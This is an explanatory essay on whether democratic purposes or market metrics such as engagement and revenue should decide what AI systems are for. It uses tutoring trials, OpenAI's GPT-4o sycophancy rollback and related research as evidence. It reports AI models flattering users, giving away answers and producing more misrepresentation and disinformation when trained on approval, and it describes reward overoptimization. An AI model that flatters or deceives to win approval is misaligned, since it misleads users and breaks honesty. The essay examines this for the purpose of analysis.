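# Democratic goals and market metrics in deciding what AI is for

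## What does it mean to give AI a purpose, and who decides it now?

Artificial intelligence can serve many aims, and somebody has to choose among them. A society can choose together, through elections, laws, public spending or citizens' assemblies, or it can leave the choice to companies, which judge their products by numbers such as sales, profit and daily users. Political theorists, economists and AI researchers disagree about how far those numbers reflect what people want, whether a public decision would do better, and what would keep such a decision in force.

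A company that wants to turn a language model (an AI that produces text) into a maths tutor for schools could build it to maximise daily use. The tutor would then do whatever brings pupils back the next day. That might mean quick answers and a lot of praise, and it might also mean good teaching if pupils enjoy it. The company could instead aim to improve how well pupils do in an exam months later, without AI help. That tutor would sometimes withhold an answer a pupil wants, and a pupil who no longer needed it would count as a success.

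Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, ran a close relative of this comparison, although neither of their targets was daily use. They took a small open model and trained it by reinforcement learning: the model holds practice conversations, each conversation gets a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers call that score the reward signal. Theirs was

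r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1) × λ

Here r_sol is the share of attempts in which the student gets the right answer after the conversation. The term r_ped is 1 if all the AI judges approve of the teaching and 0 if any of them objects, for instance because the tutor gave away the solution. The number λ sets the penalty for an objection. The tutor gave away the solution in 89.5% of test conversations with λ at zero, and in 5.4% with λ at 1.5. The stricter tutor's students also improved less on the problem at hand (by 21 percentage points, compared with 36), as expected, since students can copy a solution they have been given. The students were also language models, so the experiment provides evidence about how tutors behave but not about how children learn.

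*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that gave nearly a thousand high-school pupils access to tutors running on OpenAI's GPT-4. One tutor copied the ordinary ChatGPT interface, while the other had written instructions designed to protect learning. While pupils had access, the plain tutor raised their practice grades by 48% and the guarded one by 127%. After the researchers removed access, pupils who had used the plain tutor did 17% worse than pupils who had never had a tutor, a harm the guarded version largely avoided. Practice grades alone would therefore have made the plain tutor look successful.

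Greater use and better learning can go together, though. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a field trial in which AI chose the order of each student's practice. Compared with a fixed order, this raised scores on a written exam taken without AI by 0.15 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread). The gain seems to have come through higher engagement. So a company that aims for more use may also improve learning, but it has to measure learning to find out.

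### Goals, limits and stand-ins

An AI system's purpose is the outcome that somebody wants from it. The purpose is public when somebody chooses it on behalf of a whole political community, as with better health care or schooling. A market metric is a number that a business uses to judge success, such as revenue, daily users or time spent. Several of these metrics measure engagement, which is how often, how long and how actively people use a product.

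Market metrics often serve as proxies, which are measurable things that stand in for things that are hard to measure. Daily use, for example, might stand in for how much pupils value a tutor. Public purposes need proxies too. An unaided exam score is a proxy for learning, and a school system that aimed only to raise these scores would get some bad teaching.

The language-learning company Duolingo has both a learning aim and a market metric. Its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, said that in 2026 it was "deliberately prioritizing user growth and teaching better", according to PYMNTS's *Duolingo Bets on User Growth to Outpace AI Disruption*. The Next Web gives the growth target as 100 million daily active users by 2028, up from 56.5 million in the first quarter of 2026. To reach it, the company told investors that it would hold back on making money from its users, and the share price fell 14%.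 Daily use and near-term revenue are both market metrics, but investors did not treat them as interchangeable.

A limit rules something out, such as unlabelled fake videos or help with violent crime, while a goal sets a direction. A society can agree on limits without deciding what AI is for. An AI tutor, for example, could respect every limit that anyone has proposed and still be designed to maximise minutes of use. Much of the public argument concerns limits. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation, and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction to allow time for safeguards. These answers show majority support for restraint, but they don't show what the same people would like AI to do.

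### Where the purpose gets set

People set an AI system's purpose when they decide what to fund and build, when they train a model towards a target, and when they deploy it in a particular place.

Companies largely decide what AI gets built. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from the university's institute for human-centred AI, attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to industry, or 91.6%. Universities produced one on their own and five with companies, and two came from elsewhere. OpenAI led with 19, followed by Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11. The research group Epoch AI picks these models by hand, for technical advance, historical significance or high citation rates, so the figure covers prominent models and leaves out systems such as a hospital's in-house scheduling software.

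Saying that "industry" decides is still vague, because power inside a company can sit with founders, directors, investors or staff, and it can shift quickly. None of these groups answers to voters. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, became a publicly traded company in November 2026. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the company's founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while an independent trust with a duty to protect the company's mission can appoint a majority of the directors. It is unclear how that would work in a real conflict. OpenAI's board had formal power over its chief executive, Sam Altman, when it dismissed him in November 2023. He was back four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

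The developer's own staff control training and choose the reward signals. The λ in the tutoring experiment is a simplified version of what they adjust. When their choices go wrong, millions of people can notice. For example, OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o because the model had begun to flatter its users. Outsiders have little chance of checking such choices beforehand. Stanford HAI reports that developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

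Many more people get a say in what AI is for once it is deployed. Daly (2026) points out in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* that schools, employers and public agencies decide where AI belongs. A teacher can also use a general model for a purpose its developer never intended. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) tested how much this can achieve. They invited university instructors to design whatever AI tools they thought would help their students, then randomly assigned classes to start at once or wait a term. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science and mathematics. Instructors built Socratic coaches, exam-practice tutors and role-plays with simulated clients. Scores in exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval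 0.06 to 0.59).

The trial detected no change in engagement or satisfaction. Both estimates were slightly negative and well within the range of chance. Someone who watched only attendance, time on the course platform and student ratings would have seen no sign that the tools worked. The engagement data were rough, though, because some classes logged attendance and others logged homework or time spent. The trial compared instructors' tools with a delayed start, not with a company's standard tutor, so the claim that local design beats central design rests on comparison with other studies.

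A deployer works with what the developer supplies. One instructor in the trial described rewriting the prompt several times while the model "kept giving out details and answering discussion questions". Contracts also constrain deployers. Daly gives the example of a university that wants to keep its intellectual property private but has signed terms that let the provider reuse it. She proposes that, before signing, public agencies and school boards publish a plain-language account of what data a system needs, who may use the data and who can suspend the system. The people affected would then get time to object. This would open one of the three decisions to public objection. A school board can refuse or restrict an AI tutor, but it can't easily get a different one built.

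### Why "fairness" is not yet a goal

Companies, governments and researchers have published many similar lists of principles for AI, covering privacy, accountability, safety, transparency, fairness and human control. In *What Do We Want From AI?*, Nelson (2026), a policy scholar at Oregon State University, accepts that something like a consensus exists but doubts that it is worth much. Everyone supports fairness in the abstract, but people disagree fiercely about affirmative action, with each side calling its own position fair. Liberty and equality are both widely held values, yet more of one can mean less of the other.

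The same problem arises with the tutor. A fair tutor might give every pupil equal time, give most of its effort to the pupils who are furthest behind, or bring each pupil as far as that pupil can go, which would probably widen the gaps between them. These are all defensible readings of "fair", but they call for different reward signals. The principles can also conflict with each other. Research that Stanford HAI summarises found that gains in privacy can reduce fairness and gains in safety can reduce accuracy, and it reports that no framework exists for handling such trade-offs.

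Engineers still have to train AI towards some objective. Pérez-Ortiz (2026) writes in *Position*, a paper on AI and the environment, that frameworks tend to call for "human-centred" AI without settling whether the human is a user, a consumer or a worker, whose interests differ. In her account, developers then tend to turn this aspiration into proxies and metrics, and the trade-offs inside those metrics get little scrutiny. Where no shared direction exists, she argues, development drifts to whatever is easy to optimise. She is concerned with ecological damage, but the mechanism would apply equally to AI used in classrooms.

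### Public values as a starting point

Nelson's alternative starts from the policy scholar Barry Bozeman's idea of public values. Bozeman defines a society's public values as its normative consensus about the rights and benefits all citizens should have, the obligations citizens owe to one another and the state, and the principles on which governments should base policy. Nelson describes them more simply as goals that almost everyone endorses, even people who disagree about how to reach them.

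Bozeman developed the idea in response to the use of economic reasoning in science policy. Bozeman and Sarewitz (2005), in *Public values and public failure in US science policy*, argued that this reasoning had shifted the discussion from "to what end?" to "how much?". Economists speak of market failure when, for example, firms invest too little in research because they cannot capture the benefits. In *Public Value Science*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Bozeman later added the term "public value failure" for cases where governments invest too little in science that benefits all citizens. One of his examples is an artificial retina that can prevent blindness but costs more than $100,000, so it can succeed for its makers and still do nothing for people without good insurance.

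He also tried to find out which values Americans in fact share, by surveying more than 2,000 US citizens. According to Nelson, over 90% supported each of these:

- freedom of speech and of religion
- physical liberty
- equal access to civil rights
- gender equality
- physical safety and security

Over 80% of respondents supported protection of minority interests, access to health care, economic opportunity and privacy, which is very high for a polarised country. But Bozeman (2019), in *Public values*, also gave them short scenarios in which they had to apply the values to a decision, and their answers were inconsistent. They agreed much less about specific cases than about the list of values, which was also the complaint about "fairness".

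Nelson, who wrote a book on public values with Bozeman, grants that people disagree about what those values mean for a new technology. He argues that they are still a better base than experts' principles because they come out of a long history of political conflict and compromise, and change slowly while opinions about AI change fast. He would therefore put less weight on polls about particular policies and more on deliberation, in which citizens learn about a technology, discuss it and work out their priorities. He wants this to happen early, whereas with cars, plastics and pharmaceuticals, societies acted only after serious harm. Acting early is also difficult, however, because nobody yet knows the technology's effects.

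Nelson wants governments to do more than prevent harm, but his seven policy ideas, each matched to public values, mostly do just that. Four restrict companies or put conditions on them: labels on deepfakes, criminal liability when a chatbot encourages suicide or violence, a right of appeal against automated decisions, and community benefit plans for large data centres. Another would change who decides by putting employees and community members on the boards of AI firms, and another would pay for training workers and citizens. Only the proposal for large computing facilities at state universities would directly lead to different AI being built. It seems fairly easy to derive limits from public values. But a community needs some procedure for choosing if it is to get from "public health" to a decision about which medical AI to build first and who pays for it.

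### A commitment without a procedure

At least one leading developer has accepted that it should not decide alone what AI is for. In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles for OpenAI. Under democratisation, Altman wrote that the company must ensure that "key decisions about AI are made via democratic processes" and on egalitarian principles, not by AI labs alone.

Altman does not say which decisions are key, who would take part, or whether OpenAI would have to accept a result it disliked. He names no vote, assembly, regulator or legislature. He also reserves the right to revise the principles as the company learns more, and promises to be open about when and why. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* called it unclear how democratic decisions would work in practice while AI labs put millions into lobbying through political action committees. AI companies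 have consulted the public several times, but the April principles do not tie the commitment to any such consultation.

The Decoder's further criticism, which seems the deeper one, is that much of what Altman means by democratisation is access, with powerful AI in as many hands as possible and wide freedom for each user. OpenAI can then remain a central provider and still present itself as spreading power. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November 2026, likewise credits commercial competition with giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. Customers have real influence over products, since an AI tutor that every school refuses will not last. Daly replies that people can have considerable freedom to choose among the options on a screen but very little say over who decides which options appear.

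## How does a business metric come to decide what an AI system is for?

An AI developer sees its customers' choices mainly as numbers, such as how many people came back this week, how many paid, and how often they preferred one answer to another. Staff use these numbers to choose between versions of a model and to train the next one. Frequent use can become the purpose of a chatbot without anyone declaring it, because investors expect growth, managers turn that expectation into a target, and engineers have to show progress towards it.

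### From investors' hopes to a product measure

OpenAI is the best-documented case, because the company has explained part of its process and journalists have interviewed many of its staff. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) spoke to more than 40 current and former employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They write that the company had to justify a valuation of $500 billion and needed billions more for staff, chips and data centres. That meant it had to keep increasing the number of people who used ChatGPT and paid for it.

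*A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), by OpenAI's finance chief, presents much the same loop as a strength: computing power produces better models, which bring in users, whose revenue pays for more computing power. Friar writes of "our ability to serve customers—as measured by revenue". By that measure, the company's ability to serve customers grew tenfold between 2023, when annualised revenue was $2 billion, and 2025.

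Managers turn such expectations into company targets. OpenAI aimed for a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025 but was only about to reach that number in late July 2026 (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*). Many things affect a total like that, so a product team needs a measure closer to its own work. For ChatGPT, an important measure was the rate at which people returned each day or week.

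This measure was new to OpenAI. Nick Turley, now the head of ChatGPT, told the Times that in early 2023 the company hired an audience-measurement firm to track use by the hour, day, week and month. Until then, OpenAI had cared about whether a demonstration impressed people, and some colleagues objected, asking, "Why would it matter if people use the thing or not?" Turley had a reasonable case, since a demonstration can impress researchers and be no use to anyone else. Counting the people who come back at least gives users some influence over the decision.

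The product measure can then affect the model in two ways. In an A/B test, a company gives different users different versions of a product, compares what they do, and picks the version with the better numbers. The metric therefore selects among behaviours that already exist. In training, staff turn users' reactions into a reward signal, and the model develops new behaviour that scores well. The reward signals that OpenAI has described do not include revenue or return visits, but these can still shape the model through A/B tests. Users' approval can shape it through both A/B tests and training.

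### How the weights decide

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains updates to ChatGPT. Engineers take a model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on examples of ideal responses. Then they use reinforcement learning, with several reward signals rating each response. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's model specification (its written account of how the model should behave), and whether users like it. The choice of signals and the weight given to each affect how the model behaves.

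OpenAI has not published its formula. The simplest one that fits this description is a weighted sum:

R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is the score from one signal and each w is the weight that engineers give it. Suppose there are just two signals, quality (q) and user approval (a), and a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on quality and 0.4 on approval. A flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. Flattery earns the higher reward when

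0.6w_q + 0.9w_a > 0.8w_q + 0.4w_a

which simplifies to w_a > 0.4w_q. The flattering answer gives up 0.2 of quality and gains 0.5 of approval, and 0.2 divided by 0.5 is the tipping point.

| Weight on quality | Weight on approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.05 |

Engineers could cross that line through a combination of changes, even if no single change would cross it alone. Suppose approval starts with a weight of 0.2 and quality with a weight of 1.0. One team adds a new approval signal, which raises approval's weight to 0.3, and candour still scores higher than flattery. Another team makes an unrelated change that dilutes quality's weight to 0.7. If approval's weight were still 0.2, candour would still score higher, by 0.64 to 0.60. With both changes, the ratio of approval's weight to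 quality's is 0.43, and flattery scores higher, by 0.69 to 0.68.

Training can greatly amplify even that small a lead. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the new model close to the old one. With a penalty of strength β, the best-scoring model's odds of flattery over candour are the old odds times e^(ΔR/β), where ΔR is flattery's lead in reward. If β is 0.01, a lead of 0.05 multiplies the odds by about 148. So a model can flatter nearly all the time even though the people who set the reward weights cared more about quality than approval.

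### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's account of the update resembles the two-team example. The company combined several changes to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement).

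Before the launch, the model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests. People also seemed to like it in a small A/B test, which compares thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but according to OpenAI their hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and no launch test measured it. Managers had to weigh good test results against a few people's impressions. OpenAI writes that it went ahead because people who had tried the update responded well to it.

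OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the 27th, staff could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, and the longer account called the launch "the wrong call".

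Fortune pointed out that OpenAI's model specification already required ChatGPT to be useful to people, not to "flatter them or agree with them all the time". But nobody had turned this rule into a test that could stop a launch, whereas users' approval had become both a reward signal and a test result.

The New York Times reported employees' accounts of what happened. Engineers made many candidate versions of GPT-4o and narrowed them down to the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. A version that staff called HH stood out in the A/B test. Four employees told the paper that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. HH then went to the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for what the company calls a "vibe check". A member of that team said HH felt off because it was too eager to keep a conversation going and to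 validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. According to the reporters, HH's performance metrics outweighed the concerns about how it felt.

In both accounts, managers trusted the numbers over the testers. The accounts are hard to reconcile on how clear the warning was, since staff who opened a channel about sycophancy had noticed it. That discussion may have taken place outside the formal testing that OpenAI describes. OpenAI also refers only to "usage patterns", while the Times names the daily return rate as one of the things that made HH stand out. The return rate is more revealing, because it links the launch to the measure that the product team was already watching.

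Users had liked HH in the test, but this did not predict how the public would react. Within hours people were complaining about unearned praise, and one got the chatbot to say that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. A likely explanation is that flattery is pleasant in a single answer, which is all a thumbs-up records, but becomes obvious and then irritating over many. In this case public ridicule corrected the metric within days.

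But the correction was partial. OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, and Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. According to the Times, the company did not want to go further back and lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

Even before April, engineers had trained GPT-4o on what users liked. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), describes a method known internally as "local user preference optimization". According to a passage reproduced by the blogger ziyunli, ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and engineers trained the model on a distillation of their choices. Early versions trained heavily in this way showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning, but users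 liked them. Engineers kept relying on the signals despite warnings from some staff that overuse could make the model unsafe. A later Journal report, reprinted by To Vima, adds that people inside the company credited GPT-4o with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025.

The Times identified almost 50 cases in which someone went through a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Three of these people died, and nine went to hospital. We can't tell from these cases how often the chatbot caused or worsened a crisis, but they explain why OpenAI spent the summer of 2025 working on safety. In August it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Many users found the new model cold, and after a backlash the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

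In October Turley declared a "Code Orange". Four employees told the Times that he wrote of "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In early December Altman issued a "code red" memo. According to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, he called for "better use of user signals", the same general kind of data whose use had gone wrong in April.

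Turley's team could meet a target of 5% more daily users with faster answers or fewer errors. But flattery could also meet it, and people pursuing the target may not notice which of these changes produced the increase. OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o, the popular model, in February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chatted with it each day. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that the company had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain.

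### What OpenAI measures and sells now

OpenAI denies that it wants people hooked and calls its aim "healthy engagement." Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company builds ChatGPT to help users thrive and reach their goals, and that it tracks whether they return because returning shows the product is useful. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI writes that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly.

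Time spent and return visits are different metrics, since a tool that solves a problem in two minutes may score low on the first but high on the second. But HH did well in its A/B test partly because people came back to it, so a promise to ignore time spent would not have stopped that launch. The company's promise to block launches over bad behaviour, even when A/B tests look good, addresses the problem more directly, but it depends on managers overruling a number that they also have a target to raise.

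Until 2026, OpenAI earned most of its income from subscriptions and from businesses and developers who paid for use. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced tests of adverts for users of the free version and the cheapest subscription in the United States. The company promised that adverts would not influence answers, that it would not sell conversations to advertisers, and that it would not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. A columnist in Advisor Perspectives (2026) judged the last promise the hardest to keep.

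OpenAI's advertising revenue has grown quickly. *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), which OpenAI published on 31 August, gives an annual rate of $1 billion. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) puts the rate at $2 billion before the November sales and $3 billion just after them, a spike that may not last. Advertising is still a small part of the business. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026) reports total revenue of about $40 billion a year in August, which would make advertising's share that month roughly 2.5%. According to DoNews, ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in early December and just over 100 million of them paid, so most users bring in money only through adverts, if at all.

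Advertising changes what a conversation is worth to OpenAI. A subscriber on a flat fee pays the same for ten questions as for a thousand, and each extra question adds to OpenAI's computing costs. Advertisers pay by the view or the click, so a user who sees adverts can bring in more money with each additional conversation. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI selects adverts separately from the system that writes replies. This protects individual answers from advertisers, but OpenAI still has an incentive to increase the number of conversations. MediaPost's *OpenAI Files IPO, Eyes Ad Tools Powered By General Intelligence* (2026) predicts that the company's share listing will add to that pressure.

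Pursuing revenue can also lead a company away from mass engagement. By August 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, eWeek reports, helped by a coding tool popular with developers. OpenAI responded by winding down side projects, including its video app Sora. CTech's *Code red* describes a plan to shift towards coding tools and business customers at the expense of the consumer market. Few people would probably miss an endless supply of AI video, but OpenAI made the change to earn more revenue, and the same reasoning would have favoured video if video had been more lucrative.

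### Training a model on its audience

The GPT-4o episode involved many changes at once, and outsiders cannot rerun it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) built a small version of the process that others can repeat. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience in three settings: selling electronics, campaigning for a political candidate, and posting about a news story.

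In each setting, a model received a factual starting point, such as a product description, and wrote two competing messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with different life stories, then explained their thoughts and chose one. In the simpler training method, the researchers kept only the message that the majority preferred and trained the model to write more like it. The second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's thoughts. The researchers instructed the models to remain truthful, but the reward depended only on winning, so approval had all the weight in the weighted sum.

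Afterwards GPT-4o checked messages about 1,024 new items in each setting for harmful content. These are the percentages it flagged:

| Behaviour | Model | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained with text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in campaigns | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
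| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in posts | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation in posts | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

Behaviour got worse in nine of the ten pairs of model and behaviour. The exception was disinformation in Llama's posts, which fell from 7.78% to 6.64% with the simpler method and to 5.53% with text feedback. The trained model still won more readers, so competing for an audience does not always increase disinformation.

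The most striking figure in the abstract is a 188.6% rise in disinformation, which is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts. The trained model won 57.5% of contests against the untrained one but produced about three more disinformation posts in every hundred, which would be a lot at the scale of a social network. Other figures are weaker than they look. El and Zou present a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the figures come from different models, Llama and Qwen respectively. Qwen's 57.1% rise in sales misrepresentation with the simpler method was an increase from about nine pitches to about fifteen out of 1,024. Its win rate hardly changed, so the added misrepresentation was not winning it sales.

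One trained model advertised a watch case as "silicone" when the product description did not mention the material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80. Simulated customers and readers saw only the messages, so they could not catch either error, and specific details are more persuasive than vague ones.

Real people can check facts, return a product or stop trusting a seller, and El and Zou acknowledge that this might reduce the problem. They tested one result on humans, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This confirms that the training made the model more persuasive to people, but it doesn't show that people would keep rewarding claims they found to be false. The results also depended on how the researchers described the simulated audience. When they replaced the life stories with demographic profiles, populism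 and sales misrepresentation still rose, by 19.3% and 18.0% on average, but campaign disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The experiment is good evidence that training on approval can produce deception as a by-product, but much weaker evidence of how large the effect is.

### When the measure becomes the target

Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, was thinking of monetary policy when he observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once a government relies on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

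A proxy is correlated with a goal only across the cases people have already seen. Among ordinary answers, the ones users like are mostly the better ones, and OpenAI still considers a thumbs-down a useful sign that something went wrong. Training pushes a model toward answers that get more approval than usual. Some of these are excellent and others are flattering, and the score does not distinguish between them.

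Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let one large reward model stand in for the truth, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then optimised against the imitations. When they generated many answers and kept the one that an imitation rated highest, the true score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selection has moved from the original model's behaviour, while α and β are constants fitted to the data. The true score rises until d reaches α/2β and then falls, although the imitation's score keeps rising. Moderately optimizing a proxy can therefore improve the true score, which may be why engagement and learning rose together in the AI tutoring trial that adapted the order of students' practice. But someone watching only the proxy cannot tell when the true score starts to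 fall.

Goodhart's law assumes that people still want the original goal and have a poor measure of it. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a further step in his paper *Value Capture* (2024). A person or group begins with rich, subtle values, enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and comes to reason from the simplified version instead. Someone buys a fitness tracker to get healthier and ends up caring about the step count. A scholar who wanted to understand something starts to want citations. In these cases the goal has changed, even though the measure may be accurate.

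Nguyen thinks numbers appeal to people because they are clear and make it easy to compare results and justify decisions to strangers. Institutions strip out detail so that the numbers can be used in different contexts. People who adopt such a number as their own goal stop fitting their values to their own lives. A teacher may know that one pupil needs confidence and another needs to slow down, but a dashboard that tracks daily use will show neither need.

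The evidence from OpenAI fits Goodhart's law better than value capture. In early 2023 some staff wondered why usage should matter at all, and two years later a return rate helped decide which model hundreds of millions of people would get. That change resembles value capture, but the Model Behavior team kept its own standard and used it to object, and the company later described the launch as a mistake by that standard. Value capture would be the better diagnosis if staff stopped seeing any difference between a chatbot that people return to and one that helps them. Wong comes close to this when she argues that returning shows usefulness, but she treats returning as evidence of the goal rather than the goal itself.

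### A price tag on general intelligence

Economic measures also define success for the field as a whole. Many AI companies aim for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed meaning. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter states the purpose of AGI separately, saying it should benefit all of humanity, but the definition still gives researchers a standard for which capabilities count. Work is usually considered economically valuable when someone pays for it, so this standard gives little weight to caring for a parent at home or treating a disease whose sufferers have no money.

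The definition was also too vague for a contract. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early investor, had agreed that its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI, so the two companies needed a way to tell when that had happened. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a December 2024 report by The Information that an undisclosed agreement from the previous year set a financial test. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

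Defining intelligence as $100 billion in profit is absurd, since a company could make that much from a fairly stupid product, but the threshold makes some sense as a contract term. Investors wanted a condition that they could verify and that protected their return, and accountants can count profit. The same thing happened on a smaller scale with thumbs-up ratings, which were an available number when people needed to make a decision and the real aim was hard to measure.

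The threshold no longer appears to matter. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. They amended the partnership again on 27 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft would keep a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison and The Verge both read that phrase as the end of the clause.

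Economic value also shapes the benchmarks developers use to compare models. OpenAI published GDPval in September 2025, naming it after gross domestic product. Its designers began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within these, they picked the 44 occupations that account for the most pay and consist mainly of computer work. Experienced professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as writing a legal brief, producing an engineering design or preparing a nursing care plan. Other professionals compared the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which.

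The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in just under half of the comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI featured a figure of 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in its announcement of the model's launch.

GDPval is a better test of usefulness than most exam-style benchmarks, because experts judge finished work of a kind that somebody needs. Its occupations include nurses, pharmacists and social workers. But developers try to improve the scores they advertise, and total pay determined which jobs could count towards this one. School teachers are not among the 44 occupations, because education is not one of the nine sectors, so a developer could build a much better maths tutor without raising its GDPval score.

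## When does market demand show what people want, and when does it mislead?

A defender of markets can accept that OpenAI misread its numbers over the GPT-4o update and still think customers steer AI better than any public body could. Users complained, the company withdrew the update within days, and anyone still unhappy could try a rival's chatbot. Companies in a market make corrections like this all the time, and most are too small to make the news. But these corrections help only if what people buy and use is a good guide to what they want.

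### Hayek's case for prices

*The Use of Knowledge in Society*, by the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), gives the classic defence of markets. Hayek argued that nobody ever has full information about people's preferences and the available resources, so planning can't be, as was commonly assumed, a matter of calculating the best use of those resources. The information exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" held by separate people. A shipper knows which steamer is about to leave half empty, and an estate agent knows of openings that may be gone next week. Officials can't collect such knowledge as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences.

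Prices let people act on facts they have never heard of. In Hayek's example, a source of tin disappears, or someone discovers a profitable new use for the metal. Tin gets more expensive, so manufacturers use less of it, some switch to substitutes, and the makers of those substitutes adjust as well. Almost all of them do this without knowing what happened.

Much the same could be true of AI. Neither a developer nor a ministry could list everything that a hundred million people might do with a language model. If accountants pay for a tool that reconciles invoices and hardly anyone pays for one that writes sonnets, developers will move staff and chips towards the invoice tool without any committee having to rank the two uses.

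In the early 1950s Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved that, under certain conditions, a competitive market reaches an outcome in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Buyers and sellers must be too small to influence prices, they must know what they are trading, and their trades must not affect bystanders. There must also be a market for everything people care about. The theorem takes people's preferences as fixed, and a market can meet every condition and still leave some people destitute.

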